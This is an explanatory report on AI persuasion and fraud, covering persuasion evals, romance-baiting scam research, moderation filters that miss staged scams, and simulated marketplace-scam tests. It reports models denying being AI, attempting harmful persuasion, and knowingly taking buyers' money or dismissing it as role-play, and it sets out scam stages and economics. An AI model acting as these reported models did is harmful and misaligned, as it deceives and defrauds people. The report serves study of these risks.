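Kowal and colleagues mainly report the share of conversations in which the model's first reply is an attempt to persuade, regardless of what the simulated user ends up believing. They argue that an attempt matters even if it fails, since the same message might work on someone more vulnerable and costs very little to send to many people.

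The judge answers only yes or no because it couldn't reliably grade how hard a model was trying. On a scale with 100 levels, its accuracy was close to chance. On the yes-or-no question, it agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time. When the researchers tried other judges and another simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful statements ranged from 56% to 74%, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

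Larger gaps are informative. In one comparison, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful statements but refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered helping with a crime much better than persuading someone else to commit one.

By February 2026, when Kowal and colleagues published new results, OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped their models from arguing for the most harmful statements. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly all of them, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in 35% of cases. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

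A single figure can be misleading because a model's attempt rate can vary with how much it reasons before replying and what it is asked to argue for. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% with little reasoning but about 25% with a lot. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero however much they reasoned, but only in the most harmful category. They refused to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI only 15% to 20% of the time. This fits the experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, in which the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.6 argued for them very effectively.

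These results are now old. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists several later Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, whose card was updated in October 2026. No published run of the test seems to cover these models or the current ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The old figures are a poor guide to newer models, because the attempt rate rose and fell across Gemini Pro releases with no clear trend.

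Other people have at least repeated the test on older models. Inspect Evals' *APE*, the documentation for a public version of it, gives results from March 2026:

| Share of first replies that attempted persuasion | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controversial issues | 99% | 96% | 61% |
| Conspiracy theories | 100% | 79% | 13% |
| Against human control of AI | 98% | 93% | 20% |
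| Most harmful acts | 10% | 3% | 0% |

In a student project, Begmuratov tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the conspiracy statements. The models complied 85% to 100% of the time, roughly matching the original figures.

If a model usually refuses to argue for mass murder, that is little evidence that it would refuse to help with fraud. A terrorist appeal is recognisable from its content, but a pitch for a fake investment may look just like a pitch for a real one. Whether the pitch does harm depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the fund exists. Every model in the 2025 tests readily argued for harmless opinions, so models may also write a fraudulent pitch that looks harmless.

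### Games between models

Companies have also tested persuasion by having one model try to influence another. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, as Kowal and colleagues describe it, one model tries to get another to donate money. OpenAI scored the first model by how often the second paid and what share of its money it gave. Researchers can repeat such a test thousands of times at low cost, without risking anyone's money.

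A related OpenAI game, MakeMeSay, was still in use in April 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) explains the rules. One model has a secret codeword and must get the other to say it within 15 turns, without using the word itself. The first model loses if the other guesses the codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI calls the game a particularly simple test of manipulation and concludes from the low score that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

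Steering a conversation towards a secret word is a different skill from changing someone's opinion about the pension age, and a model can evidently be poor at one and good at the other. Grok 4.20, which did poorly at steering, was one of the models in the experiments where AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did.

MakeMePay seems closer to a scam, but the victim is still a language model, which doesn't risk losing savings or feeling ashamed as a person would. Its willingness to pay depends on its training and instructions, so a persuader may score well by exploiting habits that people don't share. Moore and colleagues found that simulated people can also respond more to bare repetition than to good arguments.

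The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval also uses a simulated user, but this matters less because the score depends on what the tested model writes, and the simulated user's reactions can't affect the model's first reply.

Google DeepMind's Money Talks test, from 2024, avoided the problem by using real people. Participants talked to a model and then decided how much of a payment to give to charity, and the amount they gave was the score. Using real participants makes the result much more informative about people, but it also limits what researchers may do.

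### What researchers may not test

The funds, supplements and campaign groups in the Google DeepMind experiments were fictitious, and participants risked no more than small bonuses. Akbulut and colleagues write that deliberately causing real harm to participants would be indefensible. An ethics committee within the company, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had really happened, then took a compulsory quiz on it.

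Explanations of this kind are necessary because nobody can give fully informed consent to a test that works only if they don't know about it. They are a reasonable remedy for deception about an invented sleeping tablet, but would not be if the participant had lost their savings or joined a violent group. The experiment on promoting conspiracy theories was about at the limit of what an explanation can remedy, since its researchers could correct the false claims straight away.

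Ethical limits also kept Akbulut and colleagues from instructing the model to act as aggressively towards real participants as towards simulated ones, so the results from real people probably understate what it can do. But they also barred participants in the policy experiments from leaving the browser window, to stop them from looking up the invented campaign groups. Someone who receives a suspicious offer at home can search for the company's name or ask a friend. The measured effects could therefore understate or overstate the effects of real manipulation.

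Researchers cannot ethically run such experiments on the most dangerous topics. Kowal and colleagues give the example of measuring how well a model recruits people for terrorism. They infer that some success is possible, because models have changed people's minds about conspiracy theories, vaccination, voting and climate change. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show how often recruitment would succeed. Even without ethical limits, an ordinary trial would probably miss a rare effect, as it would with delusions.

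The restrictions prevent researchers from harming volunteers on purpose. They could be considered too strict, because a few hundred volunteers would face far less total harm than the millions of people to whom companies already release these models, but that comparison is at least as good a reason to be more careful about releases. Researchers can also study complaints, chat logs and victims' accounts of harm that has already happened. This evidence can't show how many people resisted the same approach, but collecting it doesn't require hurting anyone.

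According to King, Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and images as well. Akbulut and colleagues say they have yet to examine settings such as mental health, companionship and romance. Participants in their experiments could finish after five turns, whereas a romance scammer may spend weeks gaining someone's trust before mentioning money.

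## Romance-baiting scams and the week-long trust experiment

Most online fraud needs little conversation. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) sorts scams by how long the criminal has to keep talking. A fake lottery prize or parcel fee takes a message or two. Fake technical support takes longer, but rarely more than a few days. Both kinds usually bring in less than $2,000 per victim. Romance-baiting can take months, and a single victim may lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

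Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026) point out in *A World of Deceit* that a personal connection lets criminal networks take more money from each person. A stranger may be able to frighten someone into paying a small fee, but few people would give a stranger their retirement savings. In a long conversation, the scammer may also never have to ask for money. Spokoyny and colleagues describe a common approach in which the scammer mentions successful investments until the victim asks to join in. The victim then thinks investing was their own idea, which is close to what Susser and colleagues mean by manipulation.

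The scam's older name, pig butchering, translates the Chinese *sha zhu pan*. According to *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024), scammers call the victim a pig that they fatten before slaughter. Many researchers now avoid the term because it degrades the victims.

### How the scam unfolds

Gilad Gressel, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues investigated these scams, and how language models could be used in them, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They posted the paper in December 2025 and published it in August 2026 in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference. They divide the scam into three stages.

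| Stage | What the victim sees | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact ("Hook") | A "wrong number" text or friendly comment, questions about work and family, then a suggestion to move to another messaging app | Low-level workers |
| Trust-building ("Line") | Frequent affectionate messages, a detailed life story, and occasional mentions of money made by investing | Low-level workers |
| Financial extraction ("Sinker") | A trading platform showing fake profits, pressure to invest more, and sudden fees or errors when the victim tries to withdraw | Senior specialists |

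The platform often lets victims withdraw a small amount at first, so a successful withdrawal doesn't show that an investment is real. Caution alone may not protect people. One victim told the researchers about refusing to invest for a long time because it seemed risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort, and later asked for help managing his own account instead.

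Scammers also choose their victims. During the first two stages, workers check whether a person has money and seems lonely or trusting, and they drop people who rarely reply or keep raising doubts. Those who reach the last stage are therefore a small and unusually receptive group.

The early stages of a romance-baiting scam can take less than two weeks. To study scammers, Spokoyny and colleagues built a system in which a language model plays a potential victim. In one 28-day conversation, which they present as representative, the scammer suggested changing apps after five days and was urging the model to install a trading app by day 12.

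### The people who write the messages

Many of the people writing these messages are captives. In *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil says traffickers took him to a compound in Myanmar, where he worked posing as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. His instructions were to make each victim fall in love within four days. He chatted with more than 100 people per shift while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons.

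Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month, or more than 1,600 a day. At that rate, most of them can't have received much more than a greeting.

The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that scam operations might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and another 100,000 in Cambodia, according to Fortune (2025). These figures are rough. Some workers come willingly because they were falsely promised well-paid office jobs.

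Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior or specialised, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They also interviewed five victims found through a Chinese support group. Workers described strict quotas, threats of violence, and inflated charges that kept them in debt. One said their family had paid $40,000 to get them out.

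The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe. This was responsible, but people who have escaped may differ from those still inside. The interviews are strong evidence of how the compounds work, but weaker evidence of how common each practice is.

The researchers reconstructed the organisation of one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, from floor plans that survivors drew and figures that its personnel staff confirmed. In this division, 87% of the staff, or roughly 260 people, made first contact with victims or built trust, while the other 13% handled money, technology and management. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to "scam labor" in general, but it comes from this single division. Dividing up the work does seem to be widespread, since 127 of the 145 insiders described workers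 systematically handing victims over to someone else.

Because of these handovers, a language model could take over the messaging without having to run a fake trading platform or launder money. Most of the work is typing friendly messages according to a plan.

### How scammers already use language models

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate, make messages sound more natural, and draft replies based on the chat so far. A smaller share described trials in which models varied the opening greetings or helped one worker keep several conversations going at once. Nobody reported a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself.

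*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, examined two sets of commercial software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. One could translate more than 100 languages and included a chatbot, based on GPT-4, that helped workers play a role. A worker with little education could use it to pass as a specialist in a technical field. The other could generate automatic replies on 15 messaging and social media platforms.

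The same supplier sold a tool that monitored employees' screens and used AI to report on their behaviour. Di Girolamo concludes that such tools can help overseers control trafficked workers. The evidence comes mainly from the software's code and marketing, which show what it was built to do but not how often people used each feature. Still, these compounds seem to have used language models to help captive workers run scams, and to monitor those workers, before using the models to replace them.

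### A week with two partners

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment in early 2025 to test whether a model could build trust by itself. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, and 10 of the other 32 withdrew. The remaining 22 were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most with university degrees.

Participants texted with two partners for a week, one of which was a language model. The researchers told them that both partners were people and that the study was about how people form relationships online. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner on WhatsApp, using only text. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. An ethics board approved the deception, staff checked the chats twice a day for signs of distress, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

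Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' manuals and victims' chats. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the model's messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's chat for use on the following days.

The human partners came from the first author's university and did this as part of their regular jobs, after six hours of training. Six hours of training doesn't make someone an expert in romance scams, although the researchers describe the human partner as one, according to Greenberg's WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026).

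On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated both partners on several scales from 1 to 5.

| Outcome | Model | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust score | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Share of participants' messages | 70% to 80% | 20% to 30% |

The difference in overall trust had a p-value of 0.007, meaning that if people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand. The model's lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. Its lead on whether the partner would keep promises could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). The weaker result on promises matters for fraud because someone about to send money needs to believe that the other person is dependable as well as a good listener.

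According to Greenberg, only one participant worked out without help that a partner was an AI. A few others had doubts, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. One participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, as when scam victims recognize warning signs they had missed. Another, simpler explanation is that picking the machine out of two partners, once told that one is a machine, is much easier than noticing it unprompted. Someone who meets a stranger online also has no second partner for comparison.

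### What 22 people can show

The trust result is stronger than you'd expect from such a small sample, because every participant rated both partners. Comparing each person's two ratings removes differences in how trusting people are in general. But with 22 pairs of ratings and a p-value of 0.007, the true difference between the partners could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 0.8 points.

The compliance result is shakier. The published percentages correspond to about 10 people installing the model's app and 4 installing the human partner's. The paper describes the model's compliance rate as significantly higher but reports no test of it. Since everyone received both requests, only the people who installed just one of the apps help to show which partner was more convincing. How many there were depends on how far the two groups overlapped:

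| Installed both apps | Only the model's app | Only the human's app | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 18% |

The last column assumes that each of these people was equally likely to choose either app. In the top row, the probability that all six would choose the same app is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The result is significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's.

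The two partners also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model asked for help with a productivity app it said it had worked on. People may be more willing to do a friend a favour than to try a game, whoever is asking. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. That is a good reason to use two apps, but it doesn't justify always giving the model the same one. If the researchers had swapped the apps between the partners for half of the participants, they could have separated the effect of the app from that of the partner.

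The ten people who withdrew also make the results less certain. The researchers say they left for lack of time or interest, but those who lost interest may well have found a partner dull or odd. If all ten had refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been about 31% and 13%.

The experiment also doesn't explain why people trusted the model more. Speed, which had put models ahead of the debaters, was probably not the reason, because here the model wrote short messages and waited minutes before replying. But it could answer throughout the day and restart the conversation after a silence, while the human partners had jobs to do. Participants sent it more than twice as many messages as they sent the human partner. They may have trusted the model more because they talked to it more, or they may have talked to it more because they liked it. To find out, researchers would have to keep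 the number of messages equal.

Gressel and colleagues think their human partners were probably less effective than real scammers, who have months of practice and a desperate need to succeed. That may be true of the best scammers, but a worker who handles a hundred chats per shift can give each person much less attention than a university employee with a few participants. The experiment shows that a model built more trust than briefly trained amateurs did, but not how either would compare with an ordinary worker in a scam compound.

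The experiment's seven days cover a realistic part of the trust-building stage. Koorimannil had four days per victim, and the scammer who wrote to Spokoyny's system pushed the trading app on day 12. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could have kept up its invented identity for three months. Both models behind the AI partner date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since released far more capable ones.

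### From installing an app to sending savings

Asking people to install an app is a relevant test because real scams often involve persuading the victim to install one. But 46% is a very poor estimate of how many people would lose money to an automated scammer.

Participants had good reason to think the app was safe, because both partners had introduced themselves as members of the team running a university study that the participants had agreed to join. Someone who gets a message from an unknown number has no such reason. The partners' link to the study probably raised both compliance rates, but it doesn't bias the comparison between the partners, since it applied to both.

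The app also cost nothing, and people could delete it a minute later. In the petition experiments described earlier, conversation had a much larger effect on signing a form than on giving away part of a bonus, and a bonus is far smaller than a pension. On the other hand, participants had not been selected for being lonely or receptive, as real victims are. They had to talk to their partners every day, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have ignored the first message.

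For these reasons, the app result can't be used to estimate how many victims a scam would have or how much they would lose. The experiment is more informative about the point at which a low-level worker hands a victim over to a specialist. A model can be useful to a criminal organisation without talking anyone out of their savings, as long as it gets people to trust their new friend enough to listen when the conversation turns to money.

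### Asking whether it is a machine

This kind of fraud would be much harder to automate if models admitted to being AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 would do so while playing the human character from the experiment. They gave each model five direct questions or demands, 20 times each in separate sessions, for 300 attempts in all. None of the models admitted to being an AI in any attempt.

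In their more recent tests, which Greenberg reported in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the other person said that using AI to deceive people was unethical and demanded an admission. When simply asked whether they were AIs, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude in none. A denial is therefore almost no evidence that someone is talking to a human, although an admission is informative.

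Anthropic told Greenberg that the original study didn't reflect its current safeguards, and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this test probably covered complete scams, including the request to invest. Both could be right, since a model may reliably refuse to pitch a fake investment but still agree to befriend someone under a false name.

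### Why the filters found nothing

Developers often run a separate program, called a moderation filter, to check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations for the test because, for ethical reasons, they didn't want to send real victims' chats to these companies. Each conversation covered seven days of contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Specialists in romance-baiting checked 40% of the conversations for realism.

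| Share of conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure is that the filters detected 0% of the romance-baiting conversations, although its table shows that they flagged some. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. One filter had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

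The zeros for OpenAI and Perspective aren't surprising, because those filters look mainly for abusive or toxic language and missed the other scams too. Llama Guard, by contrast, caught nearly all of the tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands for money, but the romance-baiting conversations contained nothing comparable. The filters judged one turn at a time, and a question about lunch, a story about a grandmother or a remark about a good year in cryptocurrency is harmless on its own. Such messages become part of a fraud through the plan that connects them, as with the companion chatbot that is warm for six weeks and then asks for money.

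Making such a filter stricter wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose it wrongly flags only one innocent message in 1,000. A friendly exchange of 300 messages would still have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm.

The conversations stopped before anyone asked for an investment, which made the test harder. A program that read a complete scam might recognise it easily, and the researchers recommend developing such detection. But if a model befriends the victim and a person then takes over, the company behind the model never sees the request for money. Other researchers have also begun to study this earlier phase. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents will help a user manipulate another person before any fraud has taken place.

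### Fewer captives or more victims

If models can do the work of trafficked people, criminals might stop trafficking them. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, told Greenberg that automation could remove the need to house, feed and guard so many workers. She also warned that automation would make scams harder to find. A compound is visible in satellite images, but a few people with computers could run an automated scam from a two-bedroom flat.

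Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable as models get cheaper and governments put more pressure on the compounds. So far, that pressure has mostly moved the compounds around. Frontline reported that after Myanmar's military raided KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border, thousands of its workers scattered to other scam companies. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds built since the crackdown in autumn 2025. In June 2026, more than 5,300 people were still believed to be trapped near the Thai border, according to the anti-trafficking group We Are Not For Sale, citing Reuters.

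Compounds may not free their workers even if models become cheaper. Insiders said in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour still cost less than using a model, and that comparison will change as model prices fall. But Mirsky told Greenberg that compounds also make money by demanding ransoms for workers' release. Holding people captive could therefore remain profitable even if a model wrote better messages for less money.

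Partial automation could even increase the demand for workers. Suppose a model let each person in the division with about 260 people doing conversational work handle three times as many chats. The syndicate could maintain the same number of chats with 87 people, or keep all 260 and triple it. It would cut staff only if it were running out of promising victims, which seems unlikely when one worker can reach 50,000 people in a month. Translation software has also widened the pool of people whom syndicates might traffic because, as Di Girolamo notes, operators can now recruit workers whatever languages they speak.

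The most likely near-term result is therefore more fraud with about the same amount of forced labour. Trafficking would probably fall sharply only if syndicates automated almost all of the trust-building stage and gave up their income from ransoms. Investigators would then also lose their best witnesses, since most of what is known about the inside of these operations comes from people who escaped.

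## Marketplace, telephone and impersonation fraud, and what it costs to run

Someone who pretends to give away furniture and asks for a delivery fee might make $50 from each victim, which won't pay a person to chat for many hours. Language models make the chat cheap, which could change small frauds like this one more than romance-baiting, where the money from a single victim can cover weeks of work.

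A language model can write material for a fraud, such as a phishing email, which impersonates a trusted sender to obtain a password or a payment. It can also advise a human scammer or talk to the victim itself. A test of one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others, since a model that gives poor advice on planning a fraud may still chat convincingly with a buyer. The week-long experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested a model's conversations with real people, but most research on models talking to victims uses simulated victims.

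### The cost of talking to people

A scammer's expected profit from one conversation is

profit = p × a − c

where p is the chance that the person pays, a is the amount they pay and c is the cost of the conversation. The scam breaks even when p equals c / a. In the table below, the human figures are invented and the model's cost comes from an experiment described in the next part.

| Who does the talking | Cost per conversation | Payment | Share of people who must pay to break even |
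| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker on $10 an hour, for 10 minutes | $1.67 | $35 | 1 in 21 |
| The same worker, for 40 hours | $400 | $40,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Language model | $0.015 | $35 | 1 in 2,300 |

If 2% of people paid the $35, the scam would lose about 97 cents per conversation using a worker but make about 68 cents using a model. If 5% of people paid in the $40,000 scam, it would make $1,600 per victim approached using a worker and $2,000 using free software. Cheaper conversation therefore adds modestly to the profits of large scams, but it can turn an unprofitable small scam into a profitable one.

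Cheaper conversations may also change which people scammers target. In a 2012 paper, Herley suggested that one reason Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria is that an implausible story drives sceptics away before they can waste a scammer's time. If a conversation costs a cent or two, scammers have much less reason to drive anyone away, so they could tell more believable stories and be more patient with sceptics.

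### A free patio set

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether current models would do this work when simply asked to. Squire works for F-Secure, a security company that sells protection against scams, but has published the full data for others to check. The November 2026 study concerns a common advance-fee scam in which a seller on a site such as Facebook Marketplace offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. In the experiment, the item was patio furniture and the fee was $70, or $35 in advance and $35 on delivery.

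Ten models played the seller, with plain instructions and no attempt to get around their safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, in one of four versions. Each model held 30 conversations of up to 12 turns with each version, for a total of 1,200. No real people took part and no money changed hands. Software sorted the conversations by what happened to the buyer's money. A human coder checked 100 of them without seeing the software's labels and agreed with the software on 92%.

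The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). The seller refused to take part in 133 and stopped to warn the buyer in 63. It played its role in the other 1,004, and the buyer paid in 73% of those.

| Buyer | What the buyer needed before paying | Paid, as a share of played conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credulous | Somewhere to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | Also a delivery date and steady terms | 87% |
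| Cautious | Also some reassurance, such as paying only half in advance | 92% |
| Guarded | Signs of an identifiable person, such as a full name or phone number | 21% |

The cautious buyer was no safer from the scam than the credulous one. If the furniture doesn't exist, paying half in advance only reduces the loss from $70 to $35.

The guarded buyer did much better, but three models still often deceived it by inventing a name or phone number. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gave the guarded buyer a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid every time. The buyer couldn't call the number because Squire had told both sides that they could communicate only in the chat. The result shows that an unchecked identity offers no protection, but not how well a real check would work.

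At least half of the payments came by the third turn. This kind of fraud doesn't need a long relationship, so it hardly matters whether persuasion grows over weeks. The models' advantage here is that they can hold a very large number of short conversations.

### Refusing, conceding and going along

The models behaved very differently, and a count of refusals would miss many of the differences.

| Seller | Played, out of 120 | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Recognised a possible scam and was paid |
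| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 119 | 104 | 2 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 120 | 102 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 107 | 99 | 4 | 29 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 120 | 90 | 29 | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.8 | 120 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 120 | 78 | 41 | 65 |
| Muse Spark | 65 | 58 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 113 | 25 | 88 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

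xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 refused outright in only three conversations but usually let the buyer pay on delivery, which protects the buyer just as well and makes the model useless to a scammer. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this with every guarded buyer except one, who walked away from GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, but they took money from most of the others. They seem to have responded to the buyer's resistance more than to the nature of the scheme. Squire reasonably recommends that tests of fraud should score what happens to the other person's money.

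Squire also searched the sellers' messages and private reasoning, the text a model generates before its reply, for signs that they recognised a possible scam. It found such signs in 472 conversations. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these, and the seller took it anyway in the other 133. Among played conversations, the buyer paid in 48% of those where the seller had recognised a possible scam and in 85% of those where the seller's readable reasoning showed no sign of this.

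In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went ahead because it decided that the arrangement was legitimate, reasoning that "I do intend to deliver", although a language model has no furniture and no way to deliver it. DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes went ahead because they reasoned that this was only a role-play. Squire observes that the models, acting as sellers, were judging their own honesty when they should have asked what the buyer could lose.

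The count of 133 is probably too low, because OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning and Squire couldn't classify any of the 90 payments to GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. The cases in which the seller noticed nothing are harder to judge, because the instructions never mentioned a scam or said that the furniture didn't exist, and an honest person could give away a patio set and charge for delivery. A model that went along may have been too trusting of the person instructing it, rather than knowingly helping a thief. The buyer is harmed either way, and real criminals also have no reason to tell the model that they are running a scam.

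Squire found that the model suspected a test in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, mostly those with Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5.5 might therefore be less careful with real buyers than these results suggest, although suspecting a test evidently didn't make Kimi K3 careful.

Muse Spark, from Meta, most often warned the buyer. In 35 conversations, the buyer, also played by Muse Spark, treated the warning as a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack a model by putting instructions in text it reads. A person probably wouldn't make that mistake, but it could matter if people let AI agents shop for them. Training that teaches an agent to ignore strangers' instructions may also teach it to ignore their honest warnings.

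### Whether such a scam would make money

Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. One $35 payment would therefore cover the model's costs for about 2,300 conversations. A scammer would pay only for the seller's side, so the break-even rate would be lower. Real people might talk for much longer before declining, but even if each conversation cost ten times as much, one payer in about 230 conversations would be enough to cover the model's costs.

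This calculation covers only the chat. The scammer also has to attract people to a listing, replace accounts that the marketplace deletes, and receive the money and move it on. Squire left all of this out of the study. With these costs included, the formula becomes

profit = p × a × k − c − f

where k is the share of each payment the scammer manages to keep and f is the cost of getting one person to start a conversation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that f is 50 cents and k is one half. The scam then needs one payer in 34. The model accounts for about 3% of the costs, so making it free would hardly help.

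Volume is another limit. If one person in 100 pays $35, a scammer needs about 2,900 conversations to take $1,000 a week. The model would cost about $43, but that many people would first have to answer the listings, and about 29 of them each week would have a reason to report the account. Once conversation is cheap, the main constraints are finding new victims and collecting their money. Collection is a serious constraint for large transfers at least. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes 3,900 cases in which its recovery team contacted banks about a total of $1.16 billion, 58% of which was frozen. A similar effort to recover $35 is unlikely.

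The share of real people who would pay, p, is unknown, and Squire's 73% payment rate among simulated buyers can't be used to estimate it. These buyers all wanted the furniture, knew they were in a simulation, and were instructed to pay once they had received a particular reassurance. Real people can ignore the message. Each model also played both seller and buyer, so a high payment rate could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Squire suggests using the same buyer model with every seller, which would at least make the comparison between sellers fairer.

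Unlike OpenAI's MakeMePay, this experiment was designed to measure willingness rather than skill. It does that well, for one scam in one language.

### When the simulated victim is suspicious

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, also had models play both scammer and victim. They paired eight models in every combination and generated 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese, covering ten types of fraud that China's Ministry of Public Security has described. Only 4.1% to 5.4% of the scams succeeded, depending on the language. The victim identified the scam in about a third of the conversations.

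The victims' instructions probably explain much of the gap between 5% and 73%. Squire's buyers wanted something and had a condition for paying. Yuan and colleagues told their victims that they were ordinary people in a potentially suspicious situation, which is more warning than most real victims get. The models and types of fraud also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But simulated victims can evidently produce very high or very low success rates, and neither rate should be used to predict how many people a scam would deceive. Yuan and colleagues give the same caution about their own figures.

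Their conversations also stopped after ten turns at most. Between 30% and 41% ended without a result, after more than nine turns on average. With more turns, some of these victims might have given in and others might have become suspicious.

The study is more useful for showing how a scam unfolds. The simulated scammers created urgency in 78% of the English conversations but only 51% of the Chinese ones, and in both languages more than 80% tried to move the victim to another channel. Victims tended to respond to urgency by delaying and to claims of authority by checking them independently. Each model's results differed significantly between the two languages, so a test in English can't establish how a model will behave in Chinese. Yuan and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused in the first turn.

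### Advising a scammer

Models have been less useful as advisers. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models at the UK's AI Security Institute. They worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and CEO fraud, in which someone impersonates an executive to get an employee to transfer money. For each crime, they asked each model a fixed series of 12 questions, two for each of six stages from planning to expansion.

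Another model, GPT-4.1, gave each of the 20,088 answers two grades from 1 to 6, one for how ready the answer was for criminal use and one for how far it went beyond what a web search would provide. A grade of 1 meant a refusal and 2 meant generic information.

On readiness for use, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could use them immediately. On information, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave fraudsters little practical help unless someone tried hard to defeat their safeguards.

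A criminal can choose the most helpful model, so the average understates the risk. Two of the models were open-weight versions that other people had altered to remove their safety training, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more for readiness. Larger and newer models didn't consistently score higher, which suggests safety training mattered more than ability.

Safeguards also worked better against some crimes than others. When the questions openly stated a criminal purpose, answers about identity theft averaged 1.17 for readiness, close to complete refusal. Answers about romance scams averaged 1.46 and those about CEO fraud 1.62. All three scores are low, but the differences fit the romance-baiting research, in which safeguards were less effective against fraud that consists of ordinary friendly or businesslike conversation.

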